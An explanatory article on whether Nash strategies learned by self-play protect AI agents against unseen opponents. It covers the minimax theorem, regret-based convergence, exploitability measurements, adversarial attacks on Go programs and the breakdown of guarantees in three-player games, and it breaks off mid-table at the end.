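# Do Nash Strategies Learned by Self-Play Protect an AI Agent Against Unseen Opponents in Multiplayer Games?

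## What does a Nash strategy guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game?

In self-play, an AI agent learns a game by playing against copies of itself and adjusting its play according to the results. Programs that learned largely in this way have reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and poker. However, the opponents an agent meets after training may behave very differently from those copies, and a strategy that did well in training may do badly against them. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) starts from this problem.

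In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. An agent that plays its part of one is guaranteed at least a certain average payoff against any opponent, including one it has never met. Games with three or more players offer no such guarantee in general, and researchers are still working out which of them keep part of it. The two-player guarantee goes back to a theorem of 1928 and can be proved in a few lines.

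### Games, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) calls this description the normal form. It covers games like rock-paper-scissors, where everyone acts once and at the same time, as well as longer games like poker, where an "action" is a complete plan for what the player will do in every situation that could arise. The payoff table for poker is enormous, but the same theory applies.

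In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In a constant-sum game, they add up to some fixed number, as in chess when a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Subtracting that number from one player's payoffs turns a two-player constant-sum game into a zero-sum game without changing either player's preferences. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so the table below lists only the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

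| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |

A row player who always picks Row 1 loses 1 every time to an opponent who has noticed, and always picking Row 2 is no better. The player can do better by randomising with a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. From here on, "payoff" means expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

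A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy earns more against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. A Nash strategy is any strategy that is part of a Nash equilibrium.

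A player's best response depends on what the others do, which an agent facing a stranger does not know. A more cautious player might consider only the worst case. For each available strategy, this player works out the lowest payoff an opponent could force, then picks the strategy for which that payoff is highest. Game theorists call this a maxmin strategy. It seems to have little to do with a Nash equilibrium, since maxmin is about safety while equilibrium is about stability, and in most games the two differ.

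### The minimax theorem and the proof of safety

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), showed that in two-player zero-sum games safety looks the same from both sides of the table. Write u(x, y) for the row player's payoff when the row player uses mixed strategy x and the column player uses mixed strategy y. The minimax theorem states that there is a number v, the value of the game, such that

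max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = v = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ].

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest limit the column player can put on the row player's winnings. The left side cannot exceed the right, because the row player cannot guarantee more than that limit. It is harder to prove that the two sides are equal when both players can randomise. With pure strategies they usually are not equal. In the table above, the row player can guarantee only −1 with a pure strategy, and the column player can set the limit no lower than 1.

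Let (x, y) be any Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and let v be the row player's payoff in it.

1. The column player's strategy y is a best response to x, so no other strategy y′ would earn the column player more.
2. What the column player gains, the row player loses. So no other y′ leaves the row player with less: u(x, y′) ≥ v for every y′.
3. The row player's strategy x is a best response to y, so u(x′, y) ≤ v for every other x′. Whatever the row player might do instead, there is an opponent, namely y, who holds the payoff to v or below.

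Step 2 shows that x guarantees v, and step 3 shows that no strategy guarantees more, so x is a maxmin strategy and v is the value. The same argument with the roles exchanged applies to the column player. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use a version of this reasoning to prove the minimax theorem, relying on Nash's result that an equilibrium exists. Von Neumann proved the theorem more than twenty years before Nash's result, so he needed a different proof.

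The guarantee depends on step 2, which uses the zero-sum condition. The definition of equilibrium implies only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It makes y the column player's best choice, but doesn't determine what happens to the row player if the column player chooses badly. In a two-player zero-sum game, any choice that lowers the column player's payoff raises the row player's by the same amount, so the row player is safe. With a third player, this no longer follows, because one opponent's loss may be another opponent's gain.

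The guarantee also holds when the opponent knows the player's strategy, as Karlin and Peres (2015) stress in *Game Theory, Alive*. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the result of the random draw. Even if the opponent learns over many rounds, the player's expected payoff in every round is at least v, whatever happened in earlier rounds, as long as the player makes a fresh draw each time.

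### Many equilibria, one value

If an agent learned one Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game and its opponent learned another, their strategies still form an equilibrium, which is not true of games in general. Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be two equilibria. The argument above shows that each player's equilibrium payoff equals their maxmin payoff, which is unique, so both equilibria give the row player the same payoff v. Now pair x₁ with y₂. Since x₁ guarantees at least v and y₂ allows at most v, the payoff is exactly v. The row player cannot get more against y₂, and the column player cannot push the payoff lower against x₁, so (x₁, y₂) is also an equilibrium.

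Nash named this property interchangeability and observed that two-person zero-sum games always have it. The paper also contains a small two-player game without it. Each player picks one of two actions, and both receive 1 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Each matching pair is an equilibrium, but if one player follows the first and the other follows the second, both lose 10. In a third equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin, and each has an expected payoff of −4.5. The equilibria are therefore not interchangeable, and their payoffs differ. Only the coin toss is a maxmin strategy in this game, so the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is not part of either equilibrium with the highest payoff.

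### The example solved

To find the equilibrium of the game in the table, suppose the row player chooses Row 1 with probability p. The row player's expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against Column 1 and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Column 2. The first payoff rises with p and the second falls, so the worst case is best when they are equal, which happens at p = 0.4, where both are 0.2. Karlin and Peres call this technique equalizing payoffs. By the same calculation, the column player chooses Column 1 with probability 0.4, which holds the row player to 0.2 whichever row they choose. The value of the game is therefore 0.2.

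A player who chooses any p other than 0.4 has a lower guaranteed payoff, and exploitability measures how much lower. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), a paper on an algorithm for solving such games, defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. A Nash strategy therefore has exploitability 0. To find the worst case in the example, it is enough to check the two pure columns, because any mixture of them gives a payoff in between.

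| Probability of Row 1 | Payoff against Column 1 | Payoff against Column 2 | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |

Splitting evenly between the rows is a mild mistake, though it looks like the natural way to be unpredictable. An opponent who always picks Column 2 reduces the average payoff from 0.2 to 0.

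### How much safety an approximate equilibrium keeps

Self-play in large games comes close to an equilibrium rather than reaching it exactly, so the guarantee would be of little practical use if it vanished at the first small error. It does not. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Call the amount that a player could gain in this way the player's deviation gain. At a profile (x, y) the row player's deviation gain is the best payoff available against y minus u(x, y). The column player's is u(x, y) minus the worst payoff that x can suffer. Add the two and u(x, y) cancels:

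sum of deviation gains = [best payoff against y] − [worst payoff of x].

Both terms on the right can be compared with the value v. The best payoff against y exceeds v by the exploitability of y, and the worst payoff of x falls short of v by the exploitability of x. The sum of the two deviation gains therefore equals the sum of the two exploitabilities. In an ε-Nash equilibrium each gain is at most ε, so the sum is at most 2ε and neither strategy can be more than 2ε exploitable.

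A strategy from an ε-Nash equilibrium can earn as much as 2ε less than the value of the game, as a small example shows. Suppose Row 1 gives the row player 0 against both columns, while Row 2 gives −ε against Column 1 and −2ε against Column 2. The value is 0, since Row 1 guarantees 0 and no payoff is higher. At the profile (Row 2, Column 1), each player could gain exactly ε by switching, so the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The row player already gets ε less than the value there, and loses another ε if the opponent switches to Column 2.

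Definitions of ε-Nash and exploitability can differ by a factor of two between papers. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) calls a profile ε-Nash only if the two players' gains add up to at most ε, which means each strategy's exploitability is also at most ε. The same paper uses "exploitability" for the sum of the gains. *Student of Games* (2021) and *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) use it for half the sum, so a profile with exploitability ε is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium when each player's gain is measured separately. In the example above, an even split by the row player against the column player's equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0.2 by the first definition and 0.1 by the second. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which definition each one uses.

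Either way, the loss grows only in proportion to the error, which is also special to zero-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoff of an ε-Nash equilibrium is always within ε of the value. For any ε > 0, however small, Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a two-player game that isn't zero-sum in which the only Nash equilibrium pays each player 500 but an ε-Nash equilibrium pays each player 1.

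### Where the guarantee stops

A Nash strategy guarantees its user at least the value of the game on average, but that value may be negative. In the worked example, the column player's Nash strategy guarantees an average loss of no more than 0.2, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller one. Karlin and Peres open with a game in which one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps what is in it. The game is worth 2/3 of a coin to the chooser, so the hider needs a payment of at least that much to be willing to play. When a game treats both players alike, its value is 0 by symmetry. The value is also 0 on average in a poker match where the players take turns in each seat, so a Nash strategy at least breaks even in the long run.

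A Nash strategy also does not maximize winnings against a weak opponent. Against an opponent who always picks Column 1, a row player who switches to Row 1 earns 2 a round. The Nash strategy earns 0.2, as it does against every opponent in this game, and even the flawed even split earns 0.5. An equilibrium strategy earns more than its guaranteed minimum only when the opponent picks an action that is not a best response to it. If the column player had a third option that paid the row player 1 in either row, the Nash strategy would earn 1 whenever the opponent used it. Choosing among the best responses in the wrong proportions does not lower the opponent's payoff against an equilibrium player.

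An equilibrium strategy can win much less against a flawed opponent than a strategy that exploits the opponent's mistakes. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measures the difference in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds that is small enough to solve almost exactly. The experiment used twelve flawed opponents, made by distorting the equilibrium strategy wherever it randomises, so that one raised too often, for instance, and another called too often. Against the worst of them, an extremely aggressive player, the equilibrium strategy won 0.018 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a standard betting unit), while an agent that had learned to recognise and exploit opponents' habits won 0.839.

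The equilibrium strategy's winnings averaged almost exactly zero across all twelve opponents, as the theory predicts, because the distortions changed only the frequencies of actions that the equilibrium itself uses. The experiment therefore probably makes equilibrium play look less profitable than it would be against people, who also choose actions the equilibrium never uses. Despite its gains, the adaptive agent did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the twelve opponents, losing 0.165 big blinds a hand to a moderate over-caller, and it also did worse against the equilibrium strategy itself.

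Finally, the guarantee applies to the average payoff, not to each round. Suppose the row player uses the Nash strategy of the worked example against an opponent who always picks Column 1. The row player wins 2 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6, so it loses most rounds even though its average payoff is 0.2 per round. After a hundred rounds its expected total is 20, but it still has about a 9% chance of being behind.

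## How does self-play reach such a strategy, and how close do trained agents come?

A single equation solved the two-by-two example, but chess and poker are far too large for that, so researchers use self-play. The agent trains against its current copy or a past version of itself, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

In naive self-play, the crudest form, the agent keeps learning whatever beats its current copy. In rock-paper-scissors, it learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. At any moment it plays one action with certainty, so an opponent who knows that action can win every round. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that naive self-play can produce strategies that are as exploitable as possible in games of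 imperfect information, where players move at the same time or can't see everything, as in poker.

But over a full cycle, the agent plays each of the three actions equally often, so its average strategy is the Nash strategy of choosing each with probability 1/3. A theorem about regret shows when such an average is close to an equilibrium.

### Regret and the proof of convergence

When two players play the same game for T rounds, a player's regret for an action is the total payoff from playing that action every round, against the same play by the opponent, minus the player's actual total payoff. For example, a player who plays rock ten times against an opponent who always plays paper loses every round. Scissors would have won all ten, so with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the regret for scissors is 20, or 2 per round. A player's average regret is the largest regret for any action,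 divided by T. A learning rule is no-regret if the average regret shrinks to zero or below as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

Let x₁, …, x_T be the row player's mixed strategies in the T rounds and y₁, …, y_T the column player's, with averages x̄ and ȳ. Let A be the row player's average payoff. Suppose the row player's average regret is at most ε₁ and the column player's is at most ε₂.

1. No fixed strategy x would have earned the row player more than A + ε₁ per round. Against y₁, …, y_T, a fixed x earns u(x, ȳ) on average, because expected payoffs are weighted averages. So u(x, ȳ) ≤ A + ε₁ for every x.
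2. The column player's average payoff is −A, because the game is zero-sum. The same reasoning gives u(x̄, y) ≥ A − ε₂ for every y.
3. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives [best payoff against ȳ] − [worst payoff of x̄] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

The left side of step 3 is the sum of the two players' deviation gains at (x̄, ȳ). Neither gain can be negative, so each is at most ε₁ + ε₂, and the average strategies form an (ε₁ + ε₂)-Nash equilibrium. The same sum equals the two strategies' combined exploitability, so each strategy's exploitability is also at most ε₁ + ε₂.

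The theorem applies to the average strategies, and the strategies from individual rounds may keep cycling. To play the average strategy, an agent can pick one of its T past strategies at random before each game and use it throughout.

### Regret matching and CFR

Regret matching is a simple no-regret rule in which the player gives each action a probability in proportion to its regret so far, counting negative regrets as zero. If no action has a positive regret, the player chooses among all actions with equal probability. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which each player draws an action. Each action's regret then changes by what that action would have earned against the opponent's draw, minus the expected payoff of the player's current mix.

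In the two-by-two example, the row player starts with an even mix. Suppose the players draw Row 1 and Column 1. Against Column 1, Row 1 earns 2, Row 2 earns −1 and the even mix earns 0.5. The regret for Row 1 therefore rises by 1.5 and the regret for Row 2 falls by 1.5, so the row player picks Row 1 with certainty in round 2. The column player, who follows the same rule, regrets not choosing Column 2 and switches to it. Against Column 2, Row 1 earns −1 and Row 2 would have earned 1. The regret for Row 2 rises by 2, while the regret for Row 1 stays the same because the player was already playing only Row 1.

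| | Regret for Row 1 | Regret for Row 2 | Next probability of Row 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **After round 1** | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| **After round 2** | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The probability keeps swinging, but its average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium's 0.4. Because the regrets depend on random draws, this holds with high probability, not certainty. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, in the worst case the number of rounds needed to get within ε of equilibrium grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error can take four times as many rounds.

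Poker has too many complete plans for any computer to store a regret for each one. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues introduced in 2007, instead applies a rule such as regret matching separately at every information state. An information state is a situation as the player knows it, such as holding two kings and facing a raise after a particular sequence of bets.

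CFR weights the regrets at each information state so that they add up. It calculates how much more an action would have earned than the player's current mix, then multiplies the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that state if the player did everything to reach it. If that probability is 10% and calling would have earned three chips more than the current mix, the regret for calling rises by 0.3. The method is called counterfactual because the weight leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the state. A player who rarely raises therefore still learns what to do after raising.

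With these weights, a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information states. Reducing each of those regrets lowers this limit, and the convergence proof applies. When CFR averages the strategies at an information state, it counts each round in proportion to the probability that the player's own choices reached that state.

A variant of CFR solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, and later CFR-based programs beat professionals at the two-player no-limit form (Fan and Farina, 2026, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*).

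### What changes when a neural network learns the strategy

Basic CFR stores a table of numbers covering every information state, which is impossible in the largest games, such as the card game Dou Dizhu with its at least 10⁵³ information states. A neural network can replace the table. It takes a description of the situation and produces a probability for each action, and it has to generalise from the situations that came up in training to those that didn't.

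The theorem does not cover this step, because it assumes that both learners have small regret, which nobody can verify across all the situations that did not come up in training. Many agents also use the final network to play, whereas the proof covers the average strategy over all rounds. Fan and Farina note that PPO, the most widely used training method of this kind, has no general convergence theorem when a neural network represents the strategy.

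Researchers therefore have to measure how close the result is to an equilibrium. In games of moderate size, a computer can calculate the exact best response to a strategy, which gives the strategy's exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast programs to do this for five games with about 6 to 27 million information states each: Liar's Dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They compared seven training methods over 7,000 runs.

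Three of the seven were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, including PPO. These make better-than-average actions more likely, limit how much each update changes the strategy, and reward randomness. The others included neural versions of CFR and of fictitious play, in which an agent keeps learning the best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies. The exact versions of both algorithms are proven to converge in two-player zero-sum games.

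None of the other four methods outperformed the general-purpose ones, and most did clearly worse, so the convergence proofs for the exact algorithms were a poor guide to which networks would be least exploitable. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies had tuned PPO badly, partly by rewarding randomness too little. They also caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tried only one version of each game-theoretic approach, and that exploitability was still falling when training stopped.

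Fan and Farina found a reason why even the better methods remain imprecise. A policy-gradient method has to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much more it earns than the player's average at that point. The usual estimator, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), calculates this from how a sampled game continued. In matching pennies, the first player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they don't. An equilibrium opponent chooses at random, so showing heads has an advantage of exactly 0, but the estimate from any one game is +1 or −1, even if the program has the exact value of every position. This noise fades when an agent learns alone and settles on its best action, but it persists at an equilibrium because the players keep randomising.

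Their remedy is to average over all the actions that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities. In three games where they could compute exploitability exactly, this method, VRPO, ended more than 15% less exploitable than tuned versions of existing methods, using about 5% more computation. They also tested it on two-player no-limit hold'em, where computing exploitability exactly is infeasible. Over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, it won 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand (plus or minus 19), whereas a player who always folds would lose 750 thousandths. That is a good result for an agent that does no search during play, but it doesn't show how much a best response could win from it.

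### Training an opponent to find the weaknesses

In large games, researchers estimate exploitability by freezing the agent and training a new opponent solely to beat it. Because the frozen agent no longer learns, it is part of the opponent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the opponent.

The result is only a lower bound, because a trained exploiter can do no better than a best response and may do much worse. In the two-by-two example, an opponent must always pick Column 2 to reveal the even split's full exploitability of 0.2. An exploiter that has learned to pick Column 2 only 80% of the time gives an estimate of 0.1. If an exploiter fails altogether, the agent may be robust or the exploiter may be weak. Researchers have built stronger exploiters to get closer to the true figure. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, ISMCTS-BR, that combines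 reinforcement learning with search.

The choice of exploiter mattered a great deal when Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agent DORA in 2021. They trained it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game in which all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A turn can allow too many combinations of orders for any program to list, so DORA selects a small set of candidates, finds an approximate equilibrium among them by regret matching, and looks for variations that would do better. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that an exact version of the method, without neural networks, converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

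DORA played 26 official games against top human players, who could first practise against it without limit. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction that reduces the effect of luck. An exploiter built with a standard reinforcement learning method won 77.0% of its games against the frozen DORA. A second exploiter, which started from DORA's networks and continued training towards a best response, won 90.5%. When DORA also searched for additional candidate orders during play, the second exploiter still won 85.8%.

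If the players take turns on each side, the value of the match is a score of 50%, so DORA could fall at least 40 points short. With only the first exploiter, the estimate would have been 27 points. Bakhtin and colleagues did not find DORA's exploitability surprising, because an exploiter of a fixed agent does not have to balance the probabilities of its own actions, which makes its task much easier than learning a strategy that nobody can exploit.

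Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports a similar test on Street Fighter II from an earlier benchmark called FightLadder. It covered five ways of training agents against one another and an agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent. The exploiters won between 88% and 100% of their games. The most elaborate method was league training, in which a population of agents compete and some specialise in finding the weaknesses of others. Its best left-side agent had an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1682, against 1082 for the agent from the simplest two-player method. Yet the exploiters beat the left-side agents from these two methods in 94% and 96% of games, respectively, so an agent's rating among its peers was almost no guide to how badly it could lose. People also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed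 low kicks.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) shows that simple self-play can reach superhuman strength in a complicated game. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players see only the part of the map near their own territory. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with no reward except for winning or losing. Over two months on the game's public two-player ladder, it came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18. But the evaluation used ladder players and earlier bots, not an exploiter trained against the frozen agent, so the agent's exploitability remains unknown.

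One of their findings fits the theory well. The agent on the ladder used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training steps. From step 4,000 onwards, this averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points. Straka and colleagues think it retains good responses to opponents that the latest network no longer meets. Averaging parameters differs from averaging strategies, but the benefit may have a similar source.

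### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go has no luck or hidden information, and its best programs have been stronger than any human for about a decade. 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, by two games to one in July 2026 after losing the first. Shin had a two-stone head start. No professional had ever beaten KataGo in an official game, even with that handicap, according to 천 (2026) in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

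Much weaker players have beaten KataGo by exploiting a flaw. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version, yet amateurs can easily beat the adversary. It lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo doesn't notice that the group is in danger until it is too late. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. It also works against other top programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

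An equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games if the players alternated colours, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. The theorem helps to explain how self-play could miss such a large weakness. KataGo's copies never used the ring attack, but this fixed strategy would probably have won a great many of the later training games, so KataGo's regret was never small.

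Go programs are easy to defend against a known attack, but new attacks keep working. KataGo's developer began adding positions from the ring attack to its training in December 2022, and the retrained program held up well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

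- **Training on attack positions.** Against KataGo's network of December 2023, a new adversary won 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. KataGo examined 512 positions per move in these games, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. Against the network of May 2024, a new ring attack won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program nearly always beat the earlier attackers. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096, as the website's page *Iterated adversarial training* reports. A different adversary, from the last round of the process, still won 42% of games at 65,536.
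- **A different kind of network.** Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small patches. Tseng and colleagues trained one with a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Ring attacks beat it too.

Based on the last result, Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is the likely cause of the problem. An agent that only plays an opponent with its own strength and way of thinking has little reason to explore unusual positions.

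The KataGo project released its first official version with support for transformer networks on July 29, 2026, and describes the new networks as stronger than all earlier ones. No one appears to have published a test of attacks on them, and the 2024 experiment gives little reason to think that a transformer alone removes the weakness. In August, Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that humans can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported the remark without any game records, so the remark is weak evidence about the newest networks.

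Even in a two-player zero-sum game, a trained agent is guaranteed only the value of the game minus the agent's own exploitability. A reputation for superhuman play doesn't show how large that exploitability is, so it still needs measuring, and a measurement made with a trained exploiter may be too low.

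## Why does the guarantee fail with three or more players?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with an exact Nash strategy earns, on average, at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent, and an agent with a nearly exact one earns at worst slightly less. Neither guarantee holds with three or more players. Even when the players start in an exact equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the agent's payoff can fall far below its equilibrium value if unseen opponents replace the other players.

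### The step that breaks

Suppose players A, B and C are in a Nash equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game, and A is the agent. As in the two-player proof, B cannot gain by changing strategy alone (step 1), and A cannot guarantee itself more than its equilibrium payoff (step 3). Step 2 fails because A no longer receives everything B loses by changing. A and C divide it, and one of the shares can be negative. For example, if B's payoff falls by 1 and C's rises by 3, A's falls by 2. A can therefore get less than its equilibrium payoff even while playing its equilibrium strategy.

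Step 2 can fail in an ordinary hand of poker. Suppose three players remain, their cards are face up, and the last card will be one of 42. A has the best hand so far. Nine of the cards would make C the winner, and four others would make B the winner. The pot holds six bets. A bets one more, C calls, and B has to call or fold. The table shows what each player can expect to collect from the pot, minus the cost of B's call, assuming nobody bets after the last card.

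| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B folds** | 6.29 | 0 | 1.71 |
| **B calls** | 6.21 | −0.14 | 1.93 |

Calling is a mistake that costs B 0.14 bets. In a two-player hand, A would gain that amount. With three players, A also loses 0.07 bets, and C gains 0.21.

An opponent can even hurt the agent without reducing its own payoff, while all players remain in equilibrium. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a large family of equilibria in a miniature poker game with four cards, in which each player puts in one chip and can bet or call one more. Player A, who acts first, uses the same strategy in all of these equilibria, and B always loses 1/48 of a chip per hand. But by betting more often with weak cards, B can raise A's loss from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip, and C gets the difference. Such transfers can happen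 even in games made up entirely of separate two-player zero-sum games.

An agent that meets two unfamiliar opponents faces two new strategies at once, but the definition of Nash equilibrium covers only one player changing strategy at a time. Two changes that would each be unprofitable alone may be profitable together, and they may lower the agent's payoff.

### The majority vote game

A three-player voting game shows the effect of a joint change. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get ½ each and the one in the minority gets −1. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern used this game to show how sharply three-player zero-sum games differ from two-player ones.

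Let b and c be the probabilities that B and C choose 0. A's own choice matters only when the other two agree, because if they disagree, A is in the majority either way. Choosing 0 instead of 1 saves A from a loss of 1 when both have chosen 0, which has probability bc, and causes that loss when both have chosen 1, which has probability (1 − b)(1 − c). The difference between the two payoffs is therefore

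[payoff from 0] − [payoff from 1] = bc − (1 − b)(1 − c) = b + c − 1.

A should choose 0 if b + c is above 1 and choose 1 if it is below 1, and the same rule applies to B and C. This leaves exactly three equilibria: everyone chooses 0, everyone chooses 1, or everyone tosses a fair coin. Every player's payoff is 0 in all three. The next table shows what happens to A if the other players leave the equilibrium.

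| A's strategy | Payoff in equilibrium | One opponent switches | Both switch to the same worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 0** | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| **Fair coin** | 0 | 0 | −½ |

In this game, a single opponent cannot hurt A by switching from the all-0 equilibrium to 1, because that opponent loses 1 and A gains ½. But if both opponents switch to 1, they form a majority and gain ½ each while A loses 1, so they have a motive to switch together that neither has alone.

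The same outcome can arise without anyone abandoning a Nash strategy. If A follows the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 0, while B and C follow the one in which everyone chooses 1, all three are using Nash strategies and A gets −1. The combination isn't an equilibrium, because A would do better to switch. Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibria are not interchangeable, so players can be harmed by having learned different ones.

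The game also shows that playing an equilibrium strategy does not make A safe. Suppose A chooses 0 with probability a. If both opponents choose 1, A gets −a on average, and if both choose 0, A gets −(1 − a). If they disagree, A gets ½, so the worst case is the lower of the first two payoffs. It is highest at a = ½, where both equal −½. The fair coin is therefore A's maxmin strategy, but it guarantees half a point less than A's equilibrium payoff. Always choosing 0 is also a Nash strategy, and it guarantees only −1.

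### Different equilibria, different payoffs

All three equilibria of the majority vote game have the same payoffs, so another game is needed to show that the unique value disappears as well. A simple way to build one is to add a dummy player to a two-player game. The dummy makes no choices, and its payoff cancels the sum of the other two. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) points out that this turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game.

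One example is the Battle of the Sexes with a third player added, a dummy who makes no choices. A wife and a husband each choose between the opera and football. If both choose the opera, she gets 3 and he gets 2. If both choose football, she gets 2 and he gets 3. If they choose differently, both get 0. The dummy loses 5 whenever the couple meet. In two equilibria the couple always meet, and in a third each picks their own favourite with probability 3/5.

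| The wife's strategy | Payoff in equilibrium | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Always opera** | 3 | 0 |
| **Always football** | 2 | 0 |
| **Opera with probability 0.6** | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| **Opera with probability 0.4** | not part of an equilibrium | 1.2 |

The wife gets 3, 2 or 1.2 depending on the equilibrium, so the game has no single value for her. Her safest strategy, the maxmin strategy, pays 1.2 whatever the husband does, but no equilibrium contains it. A program that looked for a Nash equilibrium, however accurately, would therefore never find this strategy.

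The dummy player is artificial, but it shows that the guarantee can fail in three-player zero-sum games in any way it can fail in two-player games that need not be zero-sum. It also shows that equilibria are hard to compute. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, use it to show that finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one in such a two-player game, for which no efficient method is known.

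### Why it matters who commits first

The minimax theorem states that it makes no difference which side of a two-player zero-sum game reveals its mixed strategy first, but in the majority vote game the order can change the payoff by half a point.

If A commits first, the most A can guarantee is −½, as calculated above. Now let B and C commit first, each with their own independent randomisation, and let A see the probabilities b and c before choosing. Suppose b + c is at most 1. A should then choose 1, and gets

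½ × [probability that B and C disagree] − [probability that both chose 0] = ½(b + c) − 2bc.

For a given sum b + c, the product bc is largest when b and c are equal, so A's payoff is at least ½(b + c)(1 − b − c), which is not negative when b + c is at most 1. If b + c is above 1, A chooses 0 and the same argument applies with the labels exchanged. A can therefore always get at least 0 against independent opponents whose strategies A knows.

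B and C can take that advantage away with a shared coin. Both choose 0 if it lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. A knows the plan but not how the coin will land, so A's choice differs from theirs half the time and A gets −½ on average.

| Who commits first | What A can be sure of |
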